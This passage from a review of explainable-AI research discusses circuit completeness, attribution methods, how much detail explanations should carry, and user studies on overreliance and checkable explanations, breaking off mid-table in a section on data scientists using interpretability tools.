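Besides reaching a higher level, an explanation must fit the evidence better than any alternative does, a condition called identifiability. Suppose a developer builds a detector for harmful requests and tests it on 500 harmful prompts, all rude, and 500 harmless ones, all polite. If the detector responded to rudeness instead of harm, it would classify every prompt correctly but miss a polite request for help with a poisoning. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake, but a few polite harmful ones would.

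The same reasoning explains Paulo and Belrose's result. Many different sets of features can meet an autoencoder's training goal about equally well, so a good score doesn't show that the features are the ones the model uses. Joshi and colleagues recommend tools for supporting stronger claims, including causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple model responds to changes as the network does.

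In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. "The circuit", for example, suggests that there is only one. Language models did most of the classification and agreed with one another only moderately. Joshi and colleagues stress that the result concerns wording and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

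### Is practical success enough?

Some researchers take the pragmatic view that interpretability methods should be judged by their results on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about the real task only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass the test but fail in use. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and detectors built from sparse-autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data. They accept that practical success may be enough for exploration, but argue that it is not enough where safety depends on knowing when a method will stop working.

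The rudeness detector shows that Joshi and colleagues are right about what a test can establish. But a pragmatist can agree and choose more varied tests, and testing is how researchers found the failures that Joshi and colleagues cite. A causal analysis would be more useful than further testing if it could predict which changes will cause a failure before anyone tries them. Joshi and colleagues say their framework can help with this, but acknowledge that nobody has yet validated such predictions in advance. The arithmetic study is somewhat encouraging, because knowing whether a circuit carried over helped predict where the model would fail.

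Their guarantees also depend on assumptions, for instance that each concept varies separately from the others in the data. Someone still has to test whether these assumptions hold once the system is in use, but testers can use them to decide what to look for. For example, a developer who knows that rudeness and harm always occurred together in the test data can try polite harmful requests next.

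## How complete does an explanation need to be?

The bank left the postcode out of both its published rule and its letter to a refused applicant. The omission misled people from that postcode who relied on the rule, but it didn't harm the applicant, who lived elsewhere. Formal tests of completeness can't distinguish these two cases, because they compare an explanation with the model without taking the reader into account. They can show that something is missing, but researchers need experiments with people to find out how much of the missing material anyone could use.

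### Scores that add up

Integrated gradients, a feature-attribution method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, is complete in the sense that its scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*), the change in the model's output between a baseline *b* and the input *x*. The researchers call this the completeness axiom. The score for part *i* of the input is:

(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

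The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. It averages how steeply the output responds to part *i* along the way, then multiplies that average by how far part *i* has moved.

Suppose a courier's model prices a parcel by multiplying its weight in kilograms by the distance in kilometres, so sending 2 kg over 3 km costs €6. With a baseline of zero for both, the average steepness is 1.5 for weight and 1 for distance, so the scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 for weight and 3 × 1 = 3 for distance. They add up to the full price of €6.

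A second courier charges €1.50 per kilogram plus €1 per kilometre. The same parcel still costs €6, and the scores are still 3 and 3. But a customer who halves the weight saves €3 with the first courier and only €1.50 with the second. In both cases the scores add up to the full price, but they don't show how weight and distance combine, which this customer needs to know.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the first courier's baseline is a 1 kg parcel travelling 1 km, the scores become 2 for weight and 3 for distance. They still add up correctly, to 6 − 1 = 5, but distance now seems to matter more.

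### Removing parts from a circuit

A circuit can give the same answers as the whole model and still lack parts that the model would use in other circumstances. Kevin Wang and colleagues developed a test for such missing parts in 2022, when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads that help the model choose "Mary".

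They remove the same parts from the circuit and from the model, then check whether the two still behave alike. For a model *M*, a circuit *C* and any set *K* of parts in the circuit, they calculate:

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

The symbol ∖ means "without", and *F* measures how much higher the network scores the right name than the wrong one. The circuit is complete if this difference is small for every possible *K*. If *K* is empty, the test only compares the intact circuit with the intact model. If *K* is the whole circuit, the test shows whether the rest of the model can do the task alone, which Arora and colleagues measured for their circuits.

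Imagine a model in which part A adds 4 to the score and part D adds 1. Part B is a backup that adds 4 only when A is missing. Someone proposes that the circuit consists of A and D:

| Parts removed | Model's score | Circuit's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| A and D | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose component B takes over only when component A fails. A circuit that includes A but omits B will match the model perfectly until A is removed from both. Wang and colleagues found real backups of this kind. When they disabled the attention heads that normally copy the right name, other heads took over.

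Adding B to the circuit makes every difference zero, but so does adding the entire network. Wang and colleagues therefore also require minimality, which means that every part must earn its place. For each part *v* in the circuit, there must be some set *K* of other parts for which this difference is large:

|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

B passes this test because removing it lowers the score from 5 to 1 once A is gone, even though removing it from the full circuit changes nothing. A part that only counts full stops would fail, because removing it would not change the score, whatever else was missing. Completeness and minimality thus guard against leaving out too much and including too much, respectively.

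A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tested a sample and also searched for subsets that would make the circuit and the model differ most. The search found some large differences, so their circuit was incomplete by their own standard.

A developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs this kind of completeness. If the bank's developer disables the neuron that detects the postcode, a backup might still detect it, and the system would keep refusing the same people. The refused applicants don't need to know how many parts of the network detect their address. A minimal circuit can also be far too long for most readers, since "minimal" only means that the network uses every part of it.

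### Fuller or more accurate?

Even readers who would benefit from more information may not have the time or patience for it. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied this problem with a music recommender and 17 participants with no background in computer science. The recommender first found 15 listeners with similar taste and chose artists they liked. It then used 100 decision trees to pick songs by those artists. The trees checked properties such as tempo and loudness and in effect voted on each song.

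The researchers explained the recommendations on paper and varied soundness (their word for faithfulness) separately from completeness. The soundest explanations described the 100 trees and showed a few of them. Less sound ones described a single tree that imitated the 100, or a rule about one property. To make explanations more complete, the researchers showed more of the similar listeners and added the system's confidence in each song. The most complete ones also had a flow chart of the whole process.

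After each song, up to a total of eight, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it. Each participant's score for understanding was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones in these answers and a final questionnaire. Participants also rated the effort involved and whether it was worthwhile.

| Soundness | Completeness | People | Understanding | Benefit compared with effort |
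|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | Three of the four highest scores | High |
| Low | High | 4 | Second-highest average | Highest |
| Medium | Medium | 5 | Mostly near the bottom | Low |
| High | Low | 4 | Among the worst | Low |

The medium version did badly, though Kulesza and colleagues had expected it to be the best compromise. They concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness for understanding. Sound but incomplete explanations seemed hardly worth people's effort, but people trusted the complete but unsound ones least. Three people who saw the complete but unsound explanations gave the lowest trust ratings in the study, and one of them couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up in the explanations.

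With four or five people in each group, one unusual participant could have changed the pattern. The soundest explanations were also the most complicated, which may have caused problems unrelated to their accuracy. Only the most complete versions included the flow chart, which described part of what participants had to explain. The study is therefore better evidence that an overview of the process helps than that completeness generally matters more than faithfulness.

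A more robust finding is that all 17 participants assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they had a full list of the song properties it used. After reading the list several times, one participant still asked whether the system considered the lyrics. People may therefore add things to an explanation even when it is complete.

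### What slows readers down?

Some kinds of detail take much more effort to read than others. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured this by having people apply rules about imaginary aliens. One rule might be that a grumpy alien wants vegetables when it rains. Participants checked whether a recommended meal or medicine fitted the rules and what they were told about the alien. They had to use the rules because they had no prior knowledge of aliens to rely on.

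Many of the same researchers repeated the experiment with two more tasks in Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants also had to predict what the system would recommend, and to work out whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, mainly by excluding those who failed practice questions. The increases in response time were roughly as follows:

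| What the researchers increased | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| Newly defined concepts, from 1 to 5 | About 20 seconds |
| Length, from 2 to 10 lines or from 2 to 5 terms per recommendation | About 10 seconds |
| Repetition of the same conditions, from 2 to 5 times | At most a few seconds |

In one set of rules, the newly defined concept "windy" meant that the alien was coughing or checking the news. Participants were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the whole condition wherever it applied, although the researchers had expected such names to save time. A more abstract explanation is therefore not always easier to use, because readers may first have to learn its vocabulary. However, these concepts were arbitrary, and a familiar one such as "debt" would probably take borrowers much less time.

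None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in the larger set of tasks. In the earlier experiment, two kinds did, but only with the medicines. People made more mistakes when there were more lines, but fewer when there were more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may force people to think more carefully.

Participants in both experiments were told to put accuracy before speed, so difficult explanations mostly slowed them down. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that people were much less accurate when they had to answer quickly. A nurse with one minute to check a recommendation might therefore make mistakes that participants in the two experiments avoided.

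People were also slower and less accurate when they had to work out the effect of a change than when they had to predict a recommendation. A refused loan applicant who receives only the bank's rules has to do this harder reasoning to find out what would get the loan approved. A letter that states the necessary change spares the applicant that work.

These experiments measured the drawbacks of extra detail but not its benefits, because even the shortest sets of rules contained all the information needed for the right answer.

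### Showing the whole model

If a model is simple enough, people can see its entire calculation. In a series of experiments that began in 2017, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing it helps. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some participants saw how the model weighted these features, while others saw only its prediction.

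People could predict the model's output best when it used only two properties of an apartment and they could see its weights. But people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes about an unusual apartment than people who saw only the prediction, perhaps because they had too much information to process.

The weights completely and faithfully explain the model's predicted price, but they don't show that the model has misjudged what a buyer would pay for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. Someone checking the prediction has to compare it with what they know about apartments, and studying the calculation may distract them from doing so.

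Most accurate models are harder to display. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The model adds up separate contributions from the time of day, the temperature and other properties, and readers can look up each contribution on a curve.

A single curve for the time of day hides a large difference. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 to the predicted number of rentals on a working day but subtracts 122 on a day off. The researchers can show this by drawing two curves, and can divide them further according to other conditions. The predictions improve each time, but readers have more to look at:

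| Model | Curves for the time of day | Typical error (rentals per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| One curve per property | 1 | 100 |
| One level of conditions | 2 | 74 |
| Two levels | 4 | 62 |
| Three levels | 8 | 57 |
| Model too complex to display | – | 39 |

The researchers consider two curves readable at a glance and eight too many. Going from one curve to two reduces the error by 26 rentals, but going from four to eight reduces it by only about 6. In this example, most of the benefit comes before the graph becomes hard to read.

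The researchers also compared the curves with an older display that combines one curve with heatmaps (coloured grids showing how two properties act together). Twenty-five people, from novices to experts, used both displays to work out how the prediction changes with the time of day. They answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly with the curves and 34 per cent with the heatmaps. The 13 participants who rated themselves as advanced or expert did better than the group as a whole with the curves (65 per cent) but not with the heatmaps (31 per cent).

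This comparison favours the curves, because participants always used them first and had practised on a simpler example. It also relies on only two questions, and most of the difference comes from one of them, which 40 per cent answered correctly with the curves and 12 per cent with the heatmaps. Even with the curves, participants got nearly half the answers wrong, so a model that researchers call interpretable may still be hard for people to interpret.

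### A short answer first, with detail on request

Layered explanations give a short answer first and let people ask for more, to avoid having to choose between too little and too much detail. Kulesza and colleagues suggested this because participants relied heavily on the reasons for individual songs and seldom looked at the flow chart. Those who did use the flow chart were the most likely to describe the process correctly, and half of them did. A layered version could start with the reason for one song and let curious users open the flow chart.

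In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested a related idea with 32 participants, using explanations of the data that a real estate recommendation system had learned from. According to *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a web page about the project, the four versions were a summary and a detailed account, each presented either all at once or step by step.

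Participants preferred the detailed account, which increased their trust in the system and their sense of understanding it, although it took more mental effort. Presenting the information step by step made people feel that they learned more, but it did not effectively reduce the effort. These results therefore don't support the main argument for presenting information this way, which is that it makes detail easier to absorb.

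The preference for detail seems to contradict the alien experiments, in which people found longer explanations less satisfying. The different tasks may explain this. An extra line about an alien only delayed the answer, and participants who finished sooner earned more per hour. People judging an entire system had more reason to want more information. But their ratings measure how well they felt they understood the system, not whether they could spot a problem in the data.

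In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten machine-learning experts used a tool for building models without programming. The tool offered three explanations: how the prediction changes with one property, which properties matter most overall, and how much each property contributed to a single prediction. Half of the participants studied the explanations one after another, and the other half studied them together.

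The order of the explanations did not significantly affect satisfaction (*p* = 0.38), but with only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also didn't test detail on request, since everyone received all three explanations. Experts were more critical than novices of the explanations' completeness, but the overall difference in satisfaction between them could be due to chance (*p* = 0.082). Abarca and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their results don't show whether the explanations helped at all.

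All these experiments used systems that are simple by current standards. The researchers generally knew the full explanation and could decide how much to show. No full explanation exists for a large language model. Even the circuit for "Mary" covers only one kind of sentence in a small model, and it has known gaps. A layered explanation of a modern chatbot would therefore have an incomplete bottom layer, and users who asked for everything would need to know where the researchers' knowledge ends.

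Layering also works only if people know what to ask for. Suppose the bank's website displays "Income minus debt must be at least 20", with a link to details that mention the postcode. Someone who wonders what counts as income will follow the link. Someone from the postcode who meets this threshold has no reason to, because the sentence seems to answer their question. Definitions can go in a second layer, but an exception that reverses the answer for some readers has to be in the first, unless the bank asks for the postcode before it answers.

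*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each makes up for the other's limitations, because people infer things an explanation doesn't state. The refused applicant, who knows from the bank's letter that income minus debt had to be 20, might assure a friend from postcode 4417 that this is enough to get a loan. The bank would prevent this by adding "We refuse everyone from postcode 4417, whatever their income" to the letter. The applicant can get a loan without knowing that rule, but the friend needs to know it to avoid a pointless application and to challenge the rule.

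## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system has to decide whether to accept it. An explanation should help the doctor accept the diagnosis when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. When people follow an AI system's wrong advice, researchers call it overreliance.

To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need to compare people who receive advice and an explanation with people who receive the same advice alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants. Haag conducted it because studies had conflicting results, with some reporting improvements and others negligible or negative effects. It compared decisions people made with help from explainable AI (XAI) with unaided decisions. If people do better with that help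 than without it, the advice alone may be the reason.

Studies of explanations also have to compare people's accuracy with that of the AI system alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with explained AI advice. The AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so people would have done better still by copying all its answers. A more demanding goal is complementary performance, in which people and AI together do better than either does alone.

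### More trust in right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, to give each a chance to correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and each version of each task had about 100 participants after screening. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the US law-school admission test. In the review tasks, the AI was right 84 per cent of the time and the largest bonuses required accuracy above 90 per cent, so nobody could earn them by copying the AI.

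One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted either the words that had most influenced the model or phrases that one of the researchers had chosen. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments themselves because they found no automated method that produced reasonable ones. The logic results therefore show the effect of a good argument for an answer rather than a faithful explanation of how the AI reached it.

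On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time on their own and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Adding highlights for the recommended answer did not make a significant difference, with people right 88 per cent of the time. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their combined performance on any of them.

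Although the totals were similar, explaining the recommended answer on the beer reviews and the logic questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They accepted more of its advice in both cases.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people did about 5 per cent better with highlights than with confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and may have learned to rely on it less. If so, the same kind of explanation can help or harm, depending on how easily people would notice the AI's mistakes without it.

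The researchers also adapted the explanation to the AI's confidence. When confidence was low, they highlighted evidence for both answers instead of only the recommended one. People then followed the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw the adaptive explanations written by a researcher found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence. A developer relying on these ratings would have thought the explanations were helping people make better decisions.

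### Counting the right decisions

More trust in an AI system can look like better judgement. Suppose a system advises someone on 100 yes-or-no decisions and gives the right answer on 80. Without an explanation, the person follows 70 per cent of the right advice and 50 per cent of the wrong advice. They make 56 correct decisions by following the AI and 10 by rejecting its advice, or 66 in total.

| Type of help | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Errors caught | Correct decisions |
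|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 70% (56 cases) | 50% (10 cases) | 10 | 66 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% (72 cases) | 90% (18 cases) | 2 | 74 |
| Checkable explanation | 90% (72 cases) | 40% (8 cases) | 12 | 84 |
| Copying the AI | 100% (80 cases) | 100% (20 cases) | 0 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation adds 8 correct decisions, although the person catches only 2 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 10. A study that reported only total accuracy would count this as an improvement, even though the person would make more correct decisions by copying the AI. A hospital or bank that employs people to catch the AI's errors would get very little benefit from them. Only the checkable explanation leads to better results than the AI achieves alone.

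If *r* is the share of right advice that the person follows and *w* the share of wrong advice, the number of correct decisions is:

80*r* + 20(1 − *w*)

This exceeds 80 only if the person catches more errors than the number of right answers they reject, or 20(1 − *w*) > 80(1 − *r*). Someone who follows 90 per cent of the right advice rejects 8 right answers, so they have to catch at least 9 errors. The task gets harder as AI systems improve. If the AI were right 95 times out of 100, the same person would reject 9 or 10 right answers and have only 5 errors to catch, so they could not beat the AI even if they caught every error.

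Schöffer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, urge researchers to distinguish whether people follow advice from whether they make good decisions. The two differ more when there are more than two options, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. The AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but both people can always tell when it is. When it is wrong, they solve the problem themselves, which Avery does correctly 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. Overall, Avery is right 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 per cent of the time and Blake 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 per cent, although both respond to the AI's advice in the same way.

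Fok and Weld also object to treating every error that someone accepts as a failure of judgement. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications and the AI predicts that both will repay, but only one does. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied on the AI appropriately in one case and too much in the other, though nothing distinguished the applications at the time. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer had good reason to expect the AI to be more accurate than the officer. In the example of 100 decisions, some of the AI's 20 errors might be of this kind, and no explanation could help anyone catch those.

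### Making people think first

People may rely too much on AI because they accept its explanations before thinking about the problem themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of slowing them down, called cognitive forcing functions. Some participants had to click a button to see the AI's advice and explanation, some had to make their own decision first, and some had to wait 30 seconds. For comparison, other participants saw the advice and explanation immediately or had no AI.

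The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

| Type of help | Right on all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
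| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Made to think first | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately did far worse than people without any help. Making them think first narrowed this gap but did not close it, and it didn't significantly improve their accuracy over all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its advice immediately and about 67 per cent if they had to think first. So thinking first seems to have helped people catch more of the AI's errors but also led them to reject more of its good advice. Either way, they did worse than the AI would have done alone.

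Everyone in this experiment who had an AI saw an explanation, so the results show the effect of delaying the advice, not of explaining it. People's opinions were again a poor guide, since the more they trusted and liked the system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong.

The researchers also asked participants how much they enjoyed demanding mental work. Among those who enjoyed it most, thinking first reduced agreement with wrong advice from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the others, agreement fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that thinking first mostly helped people who like thinking hard, and warned that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. Their conclusion is only partly convincing, because both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The groups differed more clearly in the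 full decision, which also included choosing a replacement.

People who make their own decision before seeing an AI's suggestion may still not study its explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants recorded their own choice first but often did not read the explanations in detail. The researchers wonder whether people would read more carefully when the AI contradicts them. This is difficult to measure because testing people on an explanation may make them pay more attention to it.

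In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compare having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion with showing them the suggestion immediately. They note that earlier studies differ both in this and in how they measure trust. Some ask people whether they trust the system, while others record whether they follow it. The meal experiment shows that these choices can affect a study's conclusions.

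### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance instead comes from people weighing the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use it.

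Suppose someone has to solve 100 problems that take three minutes each, or 300 minutes in total. An AI is right about 80 of them. If each of its explanations takes 20 seconds to check, checking all 100 takes about 33 minutes and solving the 20 problems it got wrong takes another 60, for a total of about 93 minutes. If each explanation takes two and a half minutes, the total is 310 minutes, and it would be quicker to ignore the AI. People in a hurry would be tempted to accept its answers unchecked.

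Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to decide which of four exits a path led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it recommended. When the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake. In a series of experiments, the researchers changed how hard the mazes were, how easy the explanation was to check and how much a right answer was worth:

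| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighting the path in a small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighting the path in a large maze | Decrease |
| Replacing the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right" | Increase, to about the level without an explanation |
| Colouring the path blue after it goes through a wall | Decrease to zero |
| Paying $0.50 instead of $0.01 for each correct maze | Decrease |

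Written directions contain the same information as a highlighted path, but people have to trace them through the maze step by step. The comparison therefore shows that an explanation's form can matter as much as its content. In the large mazes, highlighted paths also made people more accurate overall, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

This is the strongest experimental evidence that checkability helps. The researchers directly varied how much effort checking took, and they registered most of their predictions before collecting the data. Two of those predictions failed. The researchers had expected highlights to help in medium mazes too, and the effect of highlights in large mazes to depend on how much people enjoy demanding mental work. The result for the blue path comes from only 15 people, so it doesn't show that a clear enough warning always eliminates overreliance.

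The maze task also made explanations unusually easy to check, because anyone can recognise a wall and the researchers made sure that every wrong recommendation came with a visible mistake. The explanation for a wrong medical diagnosis can contain no mistake that a doctor could see. The experiments show that people will check explanations when doing so is easy and worthwhile, but they don't show how often real AI systems can provide such explanations.

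### When can someone verify an answer?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify whether the AI's answer is correct. They compare this to problems in computer science that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it may take a very long search to find out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, but checking a coloured map only requires looking at each border.

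The same type of explanation can help people verify one answer but not another. Suppose an AI answers "Where was Albert Einstein born?" with "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so. The reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose it calls a film review positive and highlights the sentences praising the special effects. Those sentences may be what influenced the model, but the review could still end by calling the film terrible. To find out, the reader has to read the whole review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

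Highlighting the model's reasons can still help if it exposes an obvious flaw, such as basing a lung-cancer diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons this rarely improves decisions. The AI may be wrong for a reason that sounds good, as with the film review. It may also be right for a bad reason, in which case people may reject a correct answer. Even if they don't reject it, they still have to solve the problem themselves.

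To support their claim, Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better than both. It did in the remaining three, but it also did when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, without the explanation.

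The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than the maze experiments because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and the studies differed in many other ways. One of the five is also open to dispute, since the review counts a quiz-game experiment as a success, but Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed it among those where people and AI together did not beat the AI alone.

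The theory also explains why some decisions benefit little from any explanation. A loan officer can check that an applicant earns 50 and owes 35, but not whether the applicant will repay the loan, because that depends partly on future events. An explanation can help the officer notice a wrong figure or an unlawful reason, but not verify the prediction.

An explanation must also be relevant to the decision. Fok and Weld describe a maze where people must decide which of three exits has the shortest path from the start. A path to the recommended exit is easy to check but doesn't show whether another exit is closer. They expect that people would need to see the shortest paths to all three, but they didn't test this. The other evidence for relevance is indirect, because none of the experiments varied relevance while keeping everything else the same. For example, people who saw the weights of an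 apartment-price model had all the details of its calculation but became worse at correcting its large mistakes.

An explanation can help someone make a single decision of this kind without being faithful. If an AI guessed the right exit from a maze and drew a path to it afterwards, the path would not show how the AI chose the exit, but it would still prove that the exit was correct. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can and can't do. They also limit their claim to people deciding with AI advice, so it doesn't apply to an auditor who needs to know why a model makes certain decisions.

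### Do explanations need to be stable?

People who use explanations to learn about a system need them to be stable, meaning that similar cases receive similar explanations. Suppose two nearly identical applicants are refused loans, and the main reason given is debt for one and age for the other. The loan officer can't tell whether the model treated the applicants differently or the explanation method was unreliable.

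Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, note that the feature-attribution methods LIME and SHAP can each give very different explanations for similar cases. Different methods can also disagree about the same model. The XALIGN tool displays several explanations side by side so that experts can see where they conflict and compare them with what they know about the field. The researchers applied it to credit and weather data.

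Three specialists evaluated the tool and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions. One of them, who had no background in explainable AI, found it harder to connect the different types of explanation. Their opinions don't show whether the tool would improve their decisions. The evidence that stability improves decisions is therefore much weaker than the evidence for checkability, although there are good reasons to want stable explanations. Even a stable explanation can contain nothing useful to people.

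### Do familiar concepts help?

Explanations may also be easier to use if they refer to things people already know about. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) with concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that first estimate whether named concepts are present and then use those estimates to reach an answer. A person can inspect the concepts and, in some versions, change them to see whether the answer changes.

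In one of their experiments, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from an AI. The concepts included the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Furby and colleagues compared each move with the best one according to a strategy guide. They used one model that was right about 99 per cent of the time and another that was right about 81 per cent of the time:

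| Type of help | People's accuracy with the better model | People's accuracy with the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Concepts improved accuracy with both models, and the overall difference was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042) on a one-tailed test, which can only detect an improvement. A test that could also detect harm would give about 0.084, above the usual limit of 0.05. Each group had only about 13 people, and the researchers ran several other tests, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance. Being able to change the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy. With the better model, people would also have made more of the recommended moves if they had copied the AI.

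The other experiment involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless growth in ten pictures. The model was right about seven of the ten, and the doctors were right 78 per cent of the time with its help. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

The doctors made 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally made the concepts more accurate, but not the diagnoses. Dermatologists had chosen the concepts, which included standard terms such as "plaque" and "scale", but the model apparently didn't use them as a dermatologist would. Familiar words can therefore make an explanation easier to read while giving people a false idea of how the model reasons.

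When doctors changed concepts, they initially agreed with the model in 66 per cent of cases, close to its accuracy of 70 per cent. Those who made no changes agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts helps people trust the model to the right degree. But the doctors chose when to make changes, and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis.

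### Learning new concepts from an AI

An AI that is much better than people may use concepts that no person knows yet. Explaining these concepts won't immediately help someone check a recommendation, but it could help them make better decisions later. Fok and Weld see this as a separate use of explanations, in which people learn patterns from a system and then apply them without it.

In the best-known attempt, according to Orgad and colleagues, Schut and colleagues (2025) used concept vectors to find new chess concepts that human players could learn. A concept vector, like a sparse autoencoder feature, is a direction in a network's activations. The researchers took the vectors from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught the concepts to grandmasters, who already know most of what people have written about the game.

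Chess is a good place to test whether learning a concept from AlphaZero improves people's decisions, because strong programs can judge whether a player's moves have improved. But players may improve after a lesson just from practising on the positions. To show that the concept caused the improvement, a study would need to compare them with equally strong players who study the same positions without learning the concept. Success with grandmasters would also be weak evidence that beginners would benefit, since beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise a new idea or use it correctly. And learning to choose better moves may not make a player better at noticing when AlphaZero is wrong.

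## Do explanations help the people who build and audit models?

Developers and auditors often overlooked problems when researchers gave them explanations to work with, and methods that involve no explanation often worked at least as well. Yet developers and some auditors ought to get more out of explanations than anyone else, because they can run a model on any input they choose, look inside it and change it, while a doctor or a loan officer usually sees one recommendation at a time.

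### Data scientists who trusted their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Each used one of two tools. One drew a curve showing each property's contribution, as in the bicycle-rental model, and the other applied SHAP, a feature-attribution method, to a more complicated model.

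The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when ages are missing. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
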